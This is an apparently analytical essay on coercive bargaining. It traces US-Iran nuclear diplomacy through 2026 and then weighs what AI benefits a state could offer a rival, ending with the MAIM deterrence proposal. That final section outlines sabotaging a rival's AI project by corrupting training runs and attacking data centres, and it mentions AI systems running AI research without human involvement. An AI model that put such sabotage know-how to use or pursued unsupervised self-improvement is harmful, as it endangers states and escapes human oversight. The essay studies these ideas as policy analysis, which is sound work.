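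Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said the president was "curious as to why they haven't capitulated". One reason may have been a high *q*, Iran's estimate of the chance of attack even if it complied. Araghchi gave a different reason, "Because we are Iranian." His reply suggests that Iran held out because it valued not being seen to surrender, and that no promise of safety would have changed this.

Reuters reported that Iran was considering sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest. In return, it wanted the United States to lift sanctions and recognise its right to enrich. As the next round of talks in Geneva ended on 26 February, Iranian state television reported that Tehran had rejected proposals to send uranium abroad and would keep enriching. Yet Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, announced "significant progress" and said technical talks would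 follow in Vienna the next week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). The broadcast may have been a bargaining position, or the offer may have been less firm than Reuters' sources suggested.

### The attack of 28 February

Two days after the Geneva meeting, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Israel killed Ali Khamenei on the first day with the help of American intelligence, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). According to JINSA's *Reversal of Fortunes* (2026), Trump promised at the outset that the operation would give the Iranian people a chance to take control of their country. After that, Iran's surviving leaders had little reason to believe that the United States wanted only to end the nuclear programme.

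Strictly speaking, the United States did not break a coercive assurance, because Iran had not made a deal. Defenders of the attack could add that Iran had negotiated for almost a year without agreeing to stop enrichment. But Iran had now been attacked twice during negotiations, so it had reason to fear that its government would not survive the weeks needed to negotiate a concession. Killing the leader who would have had to approve a deal also made it harder to believe that a deal would have saved him.

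We don't know whether Iran would have made an acceptable offer in Vienna. The Omani mediator's optimism is evidence that the talks still had a chance, but mediators have good reasons to sound hopeful, and the two governments remained far apart on enrichment. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the war prevented an imminent agreement or that diplomacy had already failed.

Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the waterway between Iran and Oman that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. This gave Iran something to trade besides its nuclear programme. Before the war, the United States could offer to end sanctions in exchange for nuclear limits, but now it also needed Iran to reopen the strait.

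### Bargaining over frozen money

Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, and Vice President JD Vance went to Islamabad to meet Iranian officials. When those talks failed, the United States blockaded Iran's ports. The two governments kept exchanging proposals, mostly about Iran's own money, much of it oil revenue frozen in foreign banks.

In mid-April American officials considered releasing $20 billion in exchange for Iran's entire stock of enriched uranium, according to Axios' *U.S. considers $20 billion cash-for-uranium deal with Iran* (2026). Iran, which had an estimated $24 billion frozen abroad, insisted that meaningful negotiations could not start until the United States released funds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By June it was asking for between $6 billion and $12 billion, according to Reuters (2026), while the two sides were still attacking each other.

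Iran's insistence on money before talks fits the view that it doubted American promises, since a government that expects another attack will want its benefits early. But Iran's economy was battered, so it would have wanted the money early in any case, and closing the strait had put it in a better position to demand it. Trump had long attacked Obama for sending money to Iran, which made paying in advance especially awkward for him.

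The negotiators also discussed business. Ynet reported some mediators as saying that Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, both property investors, had proposed real estate projects in Tehran and an investment fund. Iranian officials said they had suggested letting American oil and energy companies invest in Iran. Iran may have hoped that American staff and property there would discourage another attack, or it may simply have needed capital and thought Trump would like the idea.

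### What the Islamabad memorandum exchanged

The United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum of understanding on 17 June, meant to stop the war and allow 60 days for negotiating a final deal. The table summarises the text published in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

| Subject | The United States promised | Iran promised | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Not to use or threaten it | The same | From signing |
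| Shipping | To lift its naval blockade | To use its "best efforts" to give ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days | Starting at once, complete within 30 days |
| Oil | To waive sanctions on Iranian oil exports and related services | | From signing until sanctions end |
| Frozen funds | To make them fully available | | Procedures to be agreed during the talks |
| Interim restraint | No new sanctions or extra forces in the region | To keep its nuclear programme as it was | Until the final deal |
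| Enriched uranium | | To dilute it in Iran, at minimum, under IAEA supervision | On a schedule to be agreed |
| Other sanctions | To end all of them, including UN measures | | On a schedule in the final deal |
| Reconstruction | To develop a plan worth at least $300 billion with regional partners | | Details within 60 days, in the final deal |

The parties left the future of enrichment for discussion. Under paragraph 13, negotiations on a final deal would begin only once the parties had started to carry out the promises on force, the blockade, the strait, oil and frozen funds. None of these five promises concerned the nuclear programme. Three were American obligations, one was Iranian and one was mutual.

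Small Wars Journal objected that the United States was making concessions immediately while Iran mostly promised to negotiate. That is a fair description of the nuclear terms, since Iran gave up little by keeping its programme as it was when bombing had already halted enrichment. But Iran also had to start reopening the strait immediately, which the United States urgently needed. The United States would lift its blockade only in proportion to the traffic Iran restored, so neither side had to give up all its leverage at once.

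Most of the early American concessions were easy to reverse. US officials said the memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Such waivers suit a continuing exchange, but Iran can learn very little from them about long-term US intentions.

The promise on frozen funds was also hard to carry out as written. Talks could not begin until the United States had started to release the money, but the two sides were supposed to agree the procedures for releasing it during the talks. On 29 June a US official said Qatar would release $6 billion for buying American food, according to Fortune (2026), though the memorandum had promised that Iran's central bank could pay the money to anyone it chose.

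The $300 billion was the largest figure in the memorandum and the least certain benefit. The United States agreed to develop a plan but did not commit to paying for it, and the text did not name the regional partners. If Washington was counting on the Gulf monarchies, it was relying on countries that Iran had been attacking. Iran would have been sensible to value the promise at a small fraction of $300 billion.

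Iran could reverse some of its concessions. Diluting 440 kg of 60% uranium to 3.67% with natural uranium would produce nearly nine tonnes of reactor-grade material. If that stayed in Iran, Iran could enrich it again if it had working centrifuges. Exporting the uranium would have removed that option. On this point, the minimum terms of June were weaker than the concession Reuters had reported in February, when Iran was considering sending half of the material abroad.

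In Paragraph 1, the United States promised on behalf of itself and its allies not to start or threaten another war. This was stronger than an ordinary coercive assurance because it did not depend on Iran's accepting a nuclear deal. JINSA, a pro-Israel research institute in Washington, objected that the promise would remove the threat of force whether or not the nuclear talks succeeded. A country that can no longer threaten Iran has one less means of making it comply. In practice, the promise did not end the threat, and it did not reassure Iran for long.

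The day after the signing, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment identified a different weakness, the deal's vagueness. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (2026), he argued that vague nuclear agreements with Iran tend to collapse once each side acts on its own interpretation. Iran thought it could still make centrifuge parts under its 2003 agreement with the Europeans, but the Europeans disagreed. A second agreement in 2004 promised "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful, which the Europeans took to mean a permanent end to enrichment. The 2026 memorandum required Iran to preserve the "status quo" without defining it, so Iran might have dug out its buried uranium and called this a safety measure.

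An unnamed American official dismissed such worries, saying, "People shouldn't read too much into the language." The official said the unwritten understandings between the two governments mattered more. Acton replied that Iran was virtually certain to ignore anything unwritten. He recommended a detailed agreement like the 159-page deal of 2015, even if that meant allowing Iran some enrichment.

### How the agreement failed

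Ships began returning to the strait after the agreement. An average of 34 commodity vessels passed through each day, with a peak of 59 on 24 June, according to Business Standard's *US-Iran conflict*. By 28 June, however, Iranian drones had attacked commercial ships and the United States had retaliated. Iran insisted that all vessels coordinate their passage with it, even those sailing near Oman, according to The Week's *Drone attacks and airstrikes* (2026). The two sides then stood down without settling who controlled the route.

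The larger breakdown began on 7 July. After attacks on three tankers, the United States struck more than 80 Iranian military targets and reimposed oil sanctions, ending a waiver that had been due to last until 21 August. Cargoes already at sea could continue, but payments for them would go into blocked accounts. Iran fired missiles at American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait. After a second night of American strikes on 8 July, Iran extended its attacks to Jordan.

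The United States said Iran broke the agreement by attacking ships it had promised to protect. Qatar and Saudi Arabia said that tankers linked to them were among the ships attacked. The Media Line's *The Strait That Broke the Deal* reports that a US official called Iran's conduct "completely unacceptable" but said Washington would keep negotiating. But Trump said of the memorandum, "To me, I think it's over."

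Iran's foreign ministry said Iran was carefully observing its commitments in the strait and accused the United States of breaking paragraph 1 by bombing Iran. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and Iran's chief negotiator on the memorandum, said the strait would open only "through Iranian arrangements, not American threats". Iran could also point out that the memorandum promised oil waivers until sanctions ended and did not provide for revoking them early.

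Each account relies on a real promise and leaves out another. Iran could argue about tolls and routes under a clause that required only its "best efforts", but firing on tankers is very hard to reconcile with safe passage. But the ban on force contained no exception for retaliation. The memorandum called for a mechanism to monitor compliance but did not specify who would decide whether an attack had taken place or how the other side could respond.

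The United States could have withdrawn the oil waiver without bombing Iran. That would have been the natural response in a continuing exchange. Beni Sabti, an Israeli analyst quoted by The Media Line, thought the loss of oil revenue would hurt Iran more than the strikes did. American officials said the strikes were needed to protect shipping, so they may have seen the strikes as separate from enforcing the bargain.

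Iran may have risked the oil revenue it had just recovered in order to keep its control over shipping in the strait. Sabti said that Iran had been warning for weeks that it would not let ships avoid its control by sailing close to Oman. A route through Omani waters would have reopened the strait without Iran's help, leaving Washington with less reason to keep rewarding Iran for that help. This explanation is an inference from Iran's incentives. Iranian commanders may also have acted out of anger, or without the approval of the officials who signed the memorandum.

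The agreement failed over the strait, an issue both sides had expected to settle within 30 days. The parties had not got far with the nuclear provisions by then, so the agreement provides little evidence about whether sanctions relief could have persuaded Iran to accept nuclear limits in 2026.

### The September offer and the November deadlock

The United States reimposed its naval blockade. By late August, Trump had lost interest in reviving the memorandum on its original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

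In late September US officials said Trump would offer sanctions relief and release frozen funds in return for concrete steps on the nuclear programme. Ravid (2026) reported in *Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions* that Iran wanted to discuss the strait and the blockade, while Washington said there would be no deal without nuclear concessions. A US official called the indirect talks constructive but said the two sides still disagreed about "who takes which steps first". The next day Ravid (2026) reported in *U.S.-Iran talks yield little, raising odds of renewed combat* that neither side had been willing to budge.

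Each government had some reason to wait. The American official claimed that the US position was getting stronger every day as the blockade hurt Iran and more ships passed through the strait. Vance had sent a letter proposing direct talks. On 31 October Araghchi described the letter as positive, but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". Trump's party then did badly in the November midterm elections, and Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war."

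Press reports in November, citing unnamed sources, described possible terms that would let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal, and give it $6 billion to $9 billion. These figures probably reflect what intermediaries were discussing, since neither government's public position matched them.

Trump's position shifted within days. On 8 November he signalled that diplomacy could avert more fighting (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). On 12 November he wrote that the United States did not need a deal because "we've got their money … and we've got their Strait!" He told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities instead.

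The nuclear risk remained. On 13 November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran is thought to store its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access as soon as possible. It still did not know whether the nearby enrichment facility, which it had been about to inspect in June 2025, had survived the bombing.

By late November, mediators warned that fighting might resume. Washington wanted a clear plan and written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *Risk of Renewed Conflict*. Araghchi said that Iran would negotiate about its uranium enriched to 60% but would not send it abroad, and that any solution had to be part of a wider agreement on sanctions and security.

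The deadlock continued into December. A Qatari official said on 1 December that all parties were still in contact. Iran was demanding that ships follow its designated route, and American forces were escorting vessels that refused. Vance, despite his reassignment, met officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates at the White House on 3 December, but they reached no significant agreement, according to Anews' *Vance meets UAE and Qatari officials as Iran diplomatic contacts continue* (2026). Trump has warned that military operations could resume after early 2027 if Iran does not accept a "real" deal, according to Lebanon24's *تحرّك قطري جديد بين واشنطن وطهران*.

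### Two demands for assurance

By the autumn, each government was asking the other to prove that it would keep its word. "The U.S. needs assurances this time that Iran is serious," an American official told Ravid in September. The official suspected that Iran only wanted to escape its immediate difficulties, and cited the attacks on shipping in July. Araghchi asked in November what the point was of reaching an agreement "if it is violated two months later and war resumes". He said that fighting had restarted 15 days after the June agreement, though the first exchanges came by about the eleventh day and the heavier American strikes on the twentieth.

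Iran could show within months that it was serious by letting inspectors count and dilute its uranium. But Iran wanted proof that the United States would not attack in the future, and nothing the United States did this year could provide that. Another written promise would not have helped much, because Iran already had one in paragraph 1. A binding Security Council resolution was meant to back the final deal, but the United States had left the 2015 deal even though the Council had endorsed it.

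The written guarantee against future enrichment that Washington demanded could not stop a later Iranian government from rebuilding its centrifuges, just as Biden could not stop a successor from restoring sanctions. Inspectors could at least detect a new programme, but after the bombing Iran had shut them out of the most important sites. The attacks therefore made it harder for each country to reassure the other, although Iran could fix its side of the problem by letting the inspectors back in.

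Either government may have been making excuses, but Iran's doubt was reasonable because it had been attacked twice during negotiations. American doubt was also reasonable, given the attacks on shipping and Iran's refusal to let inspectors see its uranium stockpile, which had no civilian use.

### Did the attacks make the next threat stronger?

Carrying out a threat shows that the coercer is willing to use force, which should raise *p*, the chance that defiance will bring an attack. Trump said after the midterms that he would "do it again". But the war also showed Iran how an attack would hurt the United States. Iran closed the strait, prices rose, and the vice president blamed the war for an electoral defeat. The Arms Control Association judged in December that Trump was unlikely to escalate because both parties would object. An Iranian official could reasonably conclude that Trump was willing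 to attack but would struggle to sustain a long war.

The effect on *q* is easier to predict. Attacks during negotiations, the killing of Khamenei and Trump's talk of Iranians taking over their country gave Iran reasons to think that compliance would not make it safe. We don't know how much its leaders changed their minds, because there are no records of their private discussions comparable to Saddam's recordings. They had also distrusted Washington long before 2025.

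The two effects can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran had put *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2 before the first attack. If the harm from punishment, *C*, was 100, complying would have spared it 30 units of harm. If the strikes raised *p* to 0.9 and *q* to 0.6, complying would still spare it 30. Iran would find the threat much more believable but would have no more reason to comply. If the bombing had also destroyed much of what Iran had left to lose, so that *C* fell to 60, complying would spare it only 18. Schelling's advice to hold violence in reserve applies here, because a coercer cannot threaten to destroy what it has already destroyed.

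Iran's public demands fit this picture but don't prove it. Iran insisted on keeping enrichment in the spring of 2025, before any strikes, and again in February 2026, after the first attack. In November, after a war, it would still discuss enrichment only as part of a wider settlement. The strikes stopped the centrifuges but did not get Iran to promise to give them up.

Supporters of the strikes can point to paragraph 8 of the memorandum, in which Iran agreed in writing to at least dilute its uranium. Before the war, it was only reported to have considered doing so. But Iran made that promise in exchange for large economic benefits and after gaining new leverage in the strait, so the memorandum does not show what the bombing alone achieved. The return of UN sanctions in September 2025 and Khamenei's death also make it harder to compare Iran's positions before and after the attacks.

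An offer made after an attack has to make up for the damage the attack did to the coercer's credibility. In September, Trump offered Iran sanctions relief and its frozen money. Iran had received a version of both in June and lost the oil waiver within three weeks, so it had good reason to discount the new offer. The United States was also justified in not wanting to provide the benefits first, because Iran had fired on ships while the waiver was in force.

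## What AI access or benefits a state could offer a rival

A state that wants a rival to stop building a very powerful AI system could offer the rival a share in the benefits of AI, much as the United States offered North Korea reactors. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible benefits into the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and money. Other researchers add safety techniques and a place in a joint project to this list.

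An AI *model* is a program trained on large amounts of data, and its *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training the most capable models, known as *frontier* models, takes enormous numbers of specialised chips.

The table applies three questions from the nuclear cases to each offer. The answers are judgements based on how each benefit works, since no state has yet tested such a bargain.

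| Offer | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Does it help build the system the coercer wants stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models over the internet | The company running the model, or its government | Minutes to days | Somewhat, because models can produce training data and research code |
| Computing time in foreign data centres | The operator, or its government | Minutes to days | Yes, unless the operator can detect and block such work |
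| Chips delivered to the recipient | Nobody, though the seller can stop further deliveries | Delivered chips keep working for years | Yes |
| Model weights | Nobody | Never | Yes, as a starting point |
| A share of revenue | The payer | At the next payment | Only through what the money buys |
| Equity in AI companies | The government of the country where the shares are held | Days, by freezing them | Only through what the income buys, if the shares bring no inside information |
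| Safety techniques | Nobody, once the recipient has learned them | Never | Somewhat, because a more controllable model is also more useful |
| A seat in joint development | The host state or the other members | Days for access to the site, never for what scientists have learned | Yes for a research post, much less for a vote |

Gifts that a coercing state cannot take back would be the best evidence that its aims are limited, but in AI most of them would also help the rival build the system. The main exception is money already paid.

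### Models and computing time over the internet

When people use a model over the internet, the model stays in the provider's data centre and they receive only its answers. The provider can offer an older model, limit the number of requests, stop customers from modifying the model or close their accounts. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their main services in January 2025, so official access would have been a new benefit for those countries.

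Access to a frontier model might not be very valuable to China, which has frontier developers of its own. Dennis and colleagues note that most of the world can download free models close to the frontier. To count as a reward in Baldwin's sense, the model on offer would have to be clearly better than those the rival already had. But a better model would also do more to help the rival catch up, for example by generating high-quality training data for the rival's own models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) mentions that developers may restrict access to prevent this kind of imitation.

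Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to depend on foreign models for its economy and public services, and that the provider could then threaten to cut off access. A rival that had closed its own frontier programme in return for access would have no replacement. The offer would therefore make complying more attractive, but it would also give the coercer a new way to punish the rival later.

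The rival could keep its engineers and data centres so that it could restart, as North Korea did with its plutonium plants. But an AI programme that had been idle for five years would have to catch up with competitors who kept working, whereas a reactor can still make plutonium after the same break. In the earlier example, the coercer kept paying only if the target could rebuild within eight years. Suppose a rival would need two years to catch up when it first paused, and one more for each year it stayed paused. After seven years it would need nine, and the coercer would gain more by ending the payments.

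The gap might grow more slowly than that, because ideas leak. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. Ord concluded that even with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The coercer could also keep the gap from growing by pausing its own work.

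Rented computing time is more useful to a rival than access to a model, because the rival can use it to train its own systems. The operator of the computers might be able to allow ordinary work and block the training of dangerous models. Dennis and colleagues suggest that it could classify what customers are running while keeping the power to disconnect them. The arrangement would resemble supplying a light-water reactor that depends on imported fuel. But the rival would have to let a foreign operator learn something about its work, and its leading laboratories and armed forces would probably refuse.

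### Chips, weights and safety techniques

The United States and its allies have a strong position in chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) reports that Taiwan's TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips and that ASML in the Netherlands was the only company making the machines needed to print them. A rival that cannot buy such chips elsewhere would value them highly.

A seller could deliver chips in instalments and stop if the rival broke the deal, but chips accumulate, unlike the fuel oil that North Korea burned. A rival that honoured the deal for five years and then broke it would still have five years' worth of chips to train with. The chips would lose value as better ones appeared, so the seller would keep some leverage. Engineers might also build controls into the chips to prevent certain uses. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such controls would withstand a well-resourced adversary,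 which a rival great power would be.

Weights are even harder to control, because the rival can copy them, remove the safeguards and, if it has the chips, continue the training. The coercer might therefore offer the weights of a narrow model, such as one for medical research, which would reveal less about how to build a powerful general system. It would gain little by offering weights that a company had already published, since the rival could download them anyway.

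O'Keefe worries that a state could break an agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. He wants benefits that are useful to recipients but also "robust to their defection", which in practice usually means that the provider can withdraw them. Dennis and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the provider could break its promise once the recipient depends on the benefits. Measures that protect one side from a broken promise tend to leave the other side more vulnerable to one.

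Safety techniques include methods for testing models, keeping them under human control and protecting them from theft. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), sharing these techniques may advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. Jeffrey Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Hatz summarises his finding that sharing the more complex techniques required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

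Another weakness of safety techniques as an inducement is that the coercer usually wants its rival to have them, since an accident with a powerful model could harm everyone. The United States shares data on satellite positions with China for a similar reason, to prevent collisions in space. A threat to withhold safety techniques would therefore not be very believable. Even a government that wanted to dominate its rival might share them, so the rival can infer little about the coercer's aims from the offer.

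### A share of the money

A coercer could offer money, which the rival could use to hire engineers and buy chips but not to train a model directly. If the rival cannot buy the best chips at any price, money is less dangerous to give than computing power. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may also prefer money to technology of equal value because they can spend it on anything.

The difficulty is ensuring that a promise to share benefits lasts. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal O'Keefe helped to write, AI companies would commit to giving away part of their profits above a very high threshold. They would commit before earning any such profits, when doing so would cost them little. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, originally limiting its investors' returns and assigning the excess to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon this to attract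 investment.

Governments can freeze a rival's shares in the companies as easily as they froze Iran's oil revenue, even though the rival would own the shares. Payments in advance, or assets held in the rival's own territory, would be much safer for it.

They would also be very hard for a government to defend at home. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income, in 2023. Voters who are reluctant to pay for aid to poor countries are unlikely to want to pay a strategic rival. The American companies also belong to their shareholders, so a president who promised China a share of the profits would need Congress to tax the companies or buy the equity.

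### A seat in joint development

Several researchers propose an international laboratory for advanced AI, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews plans to move all the riskiest training into such a laboratory. One plan would reserve for it all training that takes more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (arithmetical operations), and another would set the limit at 10<sup>24</sup>. Both limits are below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so either plan would require the leading companies to stop developing new frontier models themselves.

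The rival would then gain a share in whatever the laboratory produced, and the coercer would also give up its separate programme, which makes this a much more serious offer than access through an internet account. But the government that controls the laboratory's site could expel foreign scientists or seize the computers. The proposed enrichment consortium for Iran ran into the same problem.

The scientists would also take home what they learned. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes security checks and restrictions on sensitive research, but a rival whose scientists could not see the important work would gain little from sending them. A coercer could instead offer the rival a vote on whether to train or release a model. This would reveal fewer secrets, and it would give the rival some protection if the coercer obeyed the vote.

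### What the main proposals require in return

Dennis and colleagues suggest making AI access conditional on joining safety agreements. Most of their report concerns low- and middle-income countries, but they briefly consider rivals. They write that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might share some benefits with competing states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive.

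They warn that the wrong benefit could make competition worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trailing state values winning the AI race at 100, thinks it has a 10% chance and expects the effort to cost 15. It stays out, because racing would cost more than the 10 it expects to gain. If shared technology raises its chance to 25%, racing brings an expected net gain of 10, so it joins. The leader could then offer it 20 to stay out. The trailing state would accept if it expected to be paid, but not if it saw only a 40% chance of payment, since the offer would then be worth 8, less than the 10 from racing. The offer would also fail if the leader paid a state that raced and lost, because the 75% chance of collecting the 20 after losing would raise the value of racing to 25.

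Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose trade as the reward. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation met agreed safety standards. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips. They might have to do both to stay certified, so a country that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own access.

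This could matter to China, which depends heavily on trade. However, the plan covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, which may be the ones a coercer most wants to stop. The plan also raises the baseline problem again because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a powerful state could restrict trade that would otherwise have taken place and then offer to ease the restrictions.

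Under O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposal, member states would commit to regulating frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping high-risk systems from non-members, partly through controls on chip exports. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and could include cheaper access to models, computing capacity, training or cash. A country that broke the rules could lose its access to frontier chips and software.

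The scheme's benefits are mainly for poorer countries, and O'Keefe leaves open whether China should join. He accepts that if China developed its own advanced chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weakened without China as a member. But China would then need the chips offered to members less. The United States could more easily make China an attractive offer while China still needed foreign chips, but that is also when the United States has the least reason to share them.

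The proposals for joint development differ in whom they aim to attract. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* promises members a share of the benefits and gives some influence over how AI develops to countries that a race would sideline. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* mainly discusses bringing AI to people whom the market serves badly, and suggests more tentatively that shared access could reduce instability between competing states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that countries often share benefits in return for something. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries that provide genetic resources receive a share of the benefits from using them.

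The proposal most clearly meant for a rival offers very little access. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted an agreement to prevent its premature creation. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of training, tracked AI chips and banned dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available. China would mainly receive American restraint. A rival that fears another country's AI may value this more than money or computing time, and it can resume its own work if the other side breaks the agreement. The draft therefore depends on each side being able to detect cheating before it falls too far behind.

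### What civilian nuclear aid did

O'Keefe modelled his proposal loosely on Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States offered other countries reactors, fuel and training for peaceful use. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promoted nuclear energy and inspected nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made a similar exchange part of international law.

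India showed how a recipient could misuse such help. Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor and the United States supplied its heavy water, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a nuclear test in May 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but it could not take back the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned.

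In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India was typical by analysing more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists.

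One objection is that governments already interested in a bomb may seek out civilian help, so the help might not be what leads them to start. Another political scientist, Matthew Kroenig, emphasises *sensitive* assistance, meaning help with producing bomb material or designing weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller accepts that energy programmes increase a country's technical ability, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. He concludes that the overall link with proliferation is weaker than many people think.

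Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements and Miller studied energy programmes, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a coercer should offer benefits that depend on continued supply and come with inspectors, and avoid those that let the recipient carry on alone. India's CIRUS reactor, for example, ran on natural uranium, so India needed much less from its suppliers than the owner of a light-water reactor would.

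Safe help is harder to separate from dangerous help in AI than in nuclear technology. A government can receive electricity from a reactor without learning to enrich uranium, but a model that is good at ordinary programming can also help to build its successor. Hatz notes other differences, including the leading role of private companies and the difficulty of detecting AI work. She argues the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China could see an American-led AI club in the same way.

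### What governments have offered and withheld

Governments have mostly used AI benefits to attract countries that are not their main rivals. Dennis and colleagues report that the United States pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries, and that its export bank authorised nearly $8 million for foreign buyers of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad. China lists "shared benefits" among the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and its premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025.

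Some of these offers are meant to discourage countries from developing frontier AI themselves. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended giving other countries access to useful AI applications so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own. It also supported data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to protect the American lead. Such offers might persuade a country that mainly wants the services, but they will not satisfy one that wants its own frontier programme because it distrusts the supplier.

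Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar joining the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. This is some evidence that AI cooperation can attract governments that are on poor terms with each other. But both already had close ties to Washington, and neither had to give up a weapons programme or anything comparable to join.

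American chip policy shows how quickly an offer can change. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into three groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), close allies would face almost no restrictions on advanced chips, while other countries would face controls on chips and on storing the weights of advanced models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule.

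Its policy towards China changed just as fast. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it said it would grant the licences, and the commerce secretary linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue.

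In these decisions, the United States used chips to bargain for minerals and money, not for limits on Chinese AI. Once China can buy a chip, the United States can threaten to stop the sales but can no longer offer the chip as a new benefit. To persuade China to restrain its AI programme, the United States would have to offer something it still withholds, such as its most advanced chips. Those chips would also do the most to help China build the system Washington wanted to stop.

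## Whether an AI offer could make the limited aims of a strike believable

A state may offer a rival benefits from AI in return for restraint while also threatening it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on threats of sabotage. The threatened government would have to judge, as Iran's leaders did, whether the other state wanted only to stop one project or wanted much more.

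### What MAIM threatens

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. A state that built it first might dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to disable the project either way, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start one.

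The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would start by reading the developers' messages. Hackers or insiders could then quietly corrupt a training run, so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, followed by missiles and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary.

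The clearest example of a project they want to deter is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine an AI researcher that works at about 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

They want states to distinguish such projects from data centres that only serve customers. A threatened state could admit inspectors to show that its sites did ordinary work. One day AI systems might inspect the sites and report only whether they were creating dangerous new models, without revealing other secrets.

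At the end of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that growing wealth and better relations will eventually let states develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with "negotiated benefit-sharing". They do not specify there who would receive what. The sharing would also come after relations had improved, too late to give a government under threat a reason to trust its rival.

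### What the threat leaves open for a state that complies

MAIM implies a coercive assurance that a state which gives up its destabilising project can keep its ordinary AI services. A government deciding whether to comply would have several reasons to doubt that assurance.

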